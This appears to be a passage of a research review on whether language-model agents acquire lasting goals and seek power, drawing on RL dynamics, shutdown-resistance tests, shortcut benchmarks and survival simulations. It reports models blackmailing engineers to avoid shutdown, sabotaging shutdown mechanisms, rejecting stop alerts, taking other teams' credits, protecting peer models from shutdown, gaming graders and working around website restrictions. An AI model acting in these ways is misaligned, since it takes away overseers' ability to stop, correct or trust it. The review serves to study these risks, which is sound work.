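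Suppose half of a model's answers contain a remark about how the grader will check the work. Those answers pass 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, and training makes each kind's new share proportional to the number of its answers that pass. The covariance between containing the remark and passing is 0.05. Dividing this by the average pass rate of 0.5 gives an increase of 0.1 in the share of answers with the remark, from 50 to 60 per cent. The remark would spread equally fast whether it caused the success or merely happened to appear in careful solutions.

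Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework for measuring these pressures. It is meant to replace verbal arguments about which traits will spread with quantities that researchers can measure in real training runs. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will favour strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

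A simple calculation shows why variety in training could matter. Suppose a model practises on 120 tasks, split evenly between environments, and each relevant task multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1. Each environment has a trick that works only there and starts with 1,000 times the weight of a general strategy. With two environments, each trick gets 60 tasks of practice and the general strategy gets all 120. The general strategy gains on each trick by a factor of 1.1^60, or about 300, which is too little to catch up. With four environments, each trick gets only 30 tasks, so the general strategy gains by a factor of about 5,300 and overtakes them. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more careful toy model, likewise finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it is very unlikely at the start.

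The problem with using this to predict goals is that many things work across environments. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic does, and it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Following the prompt also works across environments. If every environment's grader checks whether the model did what the prompt asked, following the prompt and satisfying the grader will earn the same reward, so variety alone won't favour either. Satisfying the grader has an advantage where the grader can be fooled or rewards something the prompt leaves out. Redwood Research's cheating models learned in environments like that.

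The starting point also matters. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, tendencies that are already common in a model before reinforcement learning can grow at the expense of rarer ones. Chance may also play a part. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model score its own answers and trained it on those scores, in 60 separate runs. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models had different characters. One was a party loyalist, and others claimed human-like feelings. Most of the models were consistent across their own answers. This toy experiment only covers what a model says about itself, but it illustrates how training might settle a model's character without the designers or the prompts determining which character it would be.

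### How far trained values carry

If training gave models stable preferences over outcomes, those preferences should also appear in situations unlike the ones in training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied one such failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown or sabotaged a competitor's work. The researchers traced this largely to training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat and included almost no cases where the model used tools to act. They think that in the new setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from text about how AI systems behave, including science fiction.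 It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the model may have learned little beyond how to act in that kind of story.

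Training on examples less like the test carried over better. In one set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no tools and no dilemma of its own, gave advice. Training on these conversations matched the best results from the test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

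In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on an unfamiliar benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models.

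These successes are hard to explain if training only attaches responses to particular situations. They fit the idea that a model can learn a general character, or at least general reasons, and apply them in situations it wasn't trained on. Such learning need not give the model a fixed ranking of outcomes. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone has a stable rule about its own actions, and that rule can restrain how it pursues whatever goal it has at the time. The successes could also reflect a habit of pleasing the grader, since a model could learn from the same examples that graders value ethical conduct. Højmark and colleagues' method could help test this. If Kutasov and colleagues' improved models still refused to blackmail after learning that the grader rewarded blackmail, their restraint would probably not depend on approval.

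### Taking up the goal in the prompt

Current evidence most strongly supports a tendency to take up assigned goals. Agents finish day-long tasks that someone else chose, and in the trading simulation several newer models switched from profits to emissions when the prompt changed. This tendency is not absolute, since in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 from the run without safety training took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. Evidence for lasting preferences over outcomes comes mainly from questionnaires and is a weaker guide to what an agent will do over weeks or months.

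An agent with this disposition can be coherent within each task but not across tasks. The coherence argument therefore applies to the workshop agent only within each order, unless its final goal is to serve customers and it weighs orders against each other on a single scale.

The same distinction affects goal preservation. If a customer orders a chair and the agent adopts making it as a final goal, the agent has reason to stop the customer from changing the order. If its final goal is to give customers what they ask for, it has no reason to resist the change, but it has a reason to stay in business for the next customer. Changing the order halfway through a job would show which goal an agent has only if the agent could prevent the change, since agents with either goal might comply once the new order was in force.

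## Do language-model agents seek power when no lasting goal calls for it?

If a language-model agent mostly adopts the goal in its prompt, any reason it has to seek power may last only as long as the task. The main views make different predictions about such an agent. If power is useful whatever the goal, the agent should seek it whenever it would help with the task, whether the goal comes from the prompt or the agent chooses it. If training has given the agent a desire for power for its own sake, as Turner suspects, it should seek power even when no task requires it. A means-first agent should choose projects it can finish with the tools it has.

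Models could also seek power through imitation, as Kutasov and colleagues suspected when Claude blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. When a prompt resembles a story about people or machines fighting to survive, a model may continue it the way such stories usually go, whatever goal it has.

### Agents with an assigned task

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues released in 2025, asks a model how it would respond to 76 situations. A second model judges whether each response shows behaviour such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself or deceiving people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applies the benchmark to a small OLMo-3 model at 16 points in its training. The judge flagged 25 per cent of responses after the model had been trained on example answers. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable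 answers, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. For a larger OLMo-3 model, the rate fell from 36 per cent after training on example answers to 22 per cent at the end of training.

The rate did not keep rising, as it should have if optimising a model towards any objective made it seek power. This is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because a model has little use for money or copies of itself when solving maths and programming problems.

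The benchmark also does not separate a drive to seek power from obedience to the prompt. In one scenario, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and it must describe its plan, including any steps that humans might not notice. A model that describes a covert plan could simply be following that instruction. The scoring is also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of responses on average.

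*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do rather than what they say they would do. It gave ten models seven tasks on a simulated work computer. Each task had an approved way to finish and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and the other six models did so in 6.5 per cent of their runs or less.

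The researchers then varied the tasks to find out why. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the approved route worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the approved route, the models took it in 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5 per cent if it did not.

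That last comparison is the best evidence here against a desire for power for its own sake, because a model with such a desire should have taken at least some of what it was free to take. The models appear from the logs to have been trying to finish their tasks. A review supported this reading in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the approved route first. In one task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team to keep a service running. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

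These results fit the prediction that agents will seize means that are useful for whatever task they have, although most models usually did not. Imitation of dramatic stories is a less likely explanation, since the settings were mundane and raising the stakes had no effect. But the tasks were short, so the agents had little reason to gather resources for later.

### Ten tasks in a row

An agent that expects more work has more reason to accumulate power. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer through ten tasks in a single session. The models could see the names of upcoming tasks, and extra access or tools from one task could help with the next.

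The models rarely took advantage of this. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the researchers estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro sought power in 5.6 per cent of tasks and Grok 4 Fast in none. The other five models had rates between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. Some of Gemini's apparent power-seeking was confusion, in which it started on later tasks before receiving their instructions and made up the requirements. When the researchers told a model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates do not seem to result from the judge missing obvious cases.

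In some conditions, the prompt included a threat to terminate models that passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. The threat did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking, but it changed Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. When its pass rate fell below 70 per cent, the model often went back to repair earlier tasks and wrote openly that it was doing so to get above the threshold. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model pursued it by doing more of its assigned work.

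The models abandoned tasks much less readily. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert that told the model to stop and included a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Opus argued that an attacker must have stolen the code, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message.

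According to the goal-preservation argument, an agent will resist orders to drop its goal. But a model that has learned to distrust unexpected orders would also refuse, even if it did not mind stopping. Sending the alert through a channel the model trusts would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers could not do this with Claude during a conversation.

### Shutdown and the wording of instructions

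Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested a more direct form of self-preservation. While working through maths problems, each model received a notice that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish the problems.

Google DeepMind investigated shutdown resistance by running a version of this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each wording. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away.

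| What the prompt said, or when the notice came | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the notice comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

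OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the last three versions.

A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it learned that a newer model would replace it. It should also have resisted after finishing the maths problems, when shutdown no longer threatened the task but still threatened the model. The results therefore favour a short-lived goal over a survival drive. Gemini was also unsure what the test was about. In 89 per cent of the runs where it disobeyed the advance warning, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

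One reader replied that the model might still have recognised that staying on was useful, but cared more about following explicit instructions. The results are compatible with this explanation. If so, clear instructions might not prevent other kinds of power-seeking that nobody has thought to forbid. But the explanation does not account for why the model complied so readily once the task was over, unless it had been staying on to finish the task.

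Palisade's own results are less reassuring. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and reports that several, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions usually reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. One of the prompts told the model to allow shutdown even if its task was incomplete, so unclear priorities cannot be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well on Gemini than DeepMind's own, so small differences in wording matter a great deal. But even Grok 4 resisted in the middle of a task, so its behaviour is not good evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

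Self-preservation in other tests may also depend on prompts that stress the importance of a goal. Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language, which businesses rarely use in their prompts. But the same article also describes research at two University of California campuses in which models sometimes protected other models from shutdown, even though the prompts did not stress any task. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with.

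The instrumental convergence argument gives no reason to expect this unless the other model's survival helped with something Gemini wanted. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying how people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, and neither explanation involves wanting power.

### Survival in a simulated world

Tests without an assigned task can show whether agents seek power when they have to find their own goals. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in a grid world where every step uses energy, food restores it, and agents without energy die. The prompt included the options of sharing energy and of killing other agents to take theirs, but no instruction to survive or do anything else.

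Most of the models looked for food sensibly. Once they had plenty, GPT-4.1 mini agents tended to stay where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In a harsher experiment, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition.

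The researchers then added a sentence telling the models that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign of a real survival instinct that operates when the model does not think it is playing. GPT-4o may instead have been playing a different character in response to each prompt. The prompt had already introduced death, scarcity and killing, all familiar from survival stories. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording had little effect, but the basic situation remained the same.

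Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human text, which contains a lot of reasoning about how to survive. If they are right, the models did not work out on their own that survival would help with some other goal. The models could still have a survival drive, because they could have learned one from that text.

In another experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area, after a prompt warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o and three other models entered the poison in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. The researchers interpret refusal as putting survival before the task. But the models that entered advanced about seven squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 when the route was safe. If the poison killed them on the way, entering it was a poor way to get the treasure, so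 an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have refused to enter.

### Free time

Agents behave differently when the prompt does not threaten them. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could message a human operator and had a memory that lasted ten cycles of activity. In all 18 runs, they took up projects, ran experiments on themselves or wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

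None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after the session ended. In one run, o3 designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced the code step by step and found four bugs. o3 adapted the project to its tools, as a means-first agent would, whereas an agent set on finishing the project might have asked the operator for a way to run code. But in Palisade's tests, where o3 had an assigned task to finish, it often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

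The agents in the study had little room to seek power, however, because they could only think, store notes and send messages. The prompt also encouraged exploration and told them to enjoy themselves, so they may have been imitating what people imagine a free AI would do.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of realistic records for four public services, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing plans. In 1,800 runs, the prompt either told the model to do what it wanted, told it to explore and decide what to do, or said that it had no task. In 80 per cent of these runs, the model wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time, mostly reading and rereading the records. In 32 per cent, it said that it needed an instruction. When the prompt asked for a short summary instead, the model produced something in 86 per cent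 of runs.

Agents tried to test the limits of their environment in only 0.7 per cent of all turns, and in most of those they were thinking about blocked software. Such turns were more common in an earlier experiment with an almost empty folder, at 0.87 per run compared with 0.34 in the later one. Agents with fewer materials may look harder for more, or they may have had nothing else to examine.

In most of these runs, the model seems never to have settled on a goal, which limits the argument that an agent with a new goal in every session will seek power every time. But the study mostly used small or older models, which may have been inactive because they lacked initiative that newer models would have.

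### Choosing goals with real tools

Agents in the AI Village, a long-running project by the research group AI Digest, have computers and internet access, and occasionally choose their own goals. In October 2025, they picked generative art, news digests and bots for fetching NASA pictures (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). In December, they built dashboards and a system for managing their memories (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). In February 2026, they compiled a timeline of 487 events in the Village's history (AI Digest, *Pick your own goal*, 2026).

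The memory system is the closest of these to an instrumentally convergent goal, since a better memory helps with almost anything. But the agents regularly lose track of earlier work, so they might have built it just to fix that problem. The other projects look more like things people ask assistants to make. As Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* points out, the Village is not a controlled experiment, so these choices can't show whether the agents considered getting money or more computing power and decided against it.

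*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its designers wanted the agents to keep themselves going. They ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks. Each had a budget that its own activity used up, and an agent that ran out would die. At first, the agents mostly responded to messages. The software's standard prompt told them not to pursue self-preservation or resources, so the researchers removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, though other changes around the same time may have contributed.

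Even so, none of the agents earned enough to survive, and the researchers had to give each one $15 a day. One agent sold a book of its essays for $5. The agents together also devised a plan to move an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if its host computer failed, a clear example of planning for survival. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. Masumori and colleagues conclude that the language models were much better at solving assigned problems than at finding and solving problems whose solutions would help them persist.

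OpenLife shows that a lasting goal need not lead to aggressive power-seeking, at least in agents of limited ability under human supervision. It cannot show that agents come to want survival on their own, because the setup made survival important.

A simulation by the company Emergence AI had a more violent result. Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026) describes five worlds of ten agents each, which ran for just over two weeks without human interference. The agents had different roles, a currency and the ability to form governments. According to the magazine Shaastra, society broke down in every world but one, and agents in one of them set fire to a virtual police station. Another agent voted to delete itself after facing the consequences of its actions. Assigning roles in a simulated society encourages agents to act out stories, and both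 theft and self-destruction fit such stories, so the experiment does little to distinguish a drive for power from role-play.

### Unintended actions in real use

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This looks more like overreach to complete a task than pursuit of a longer-lived aim, and it resembles what Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found when they blocked the approved route. The incidents cannot settle which it was by themselves, because nobody removed the task to see whether the overreach would stop. An agent that kept its access after finishing, or took resources that none of its tasks required, would be better evidence of a longer-lived aim.
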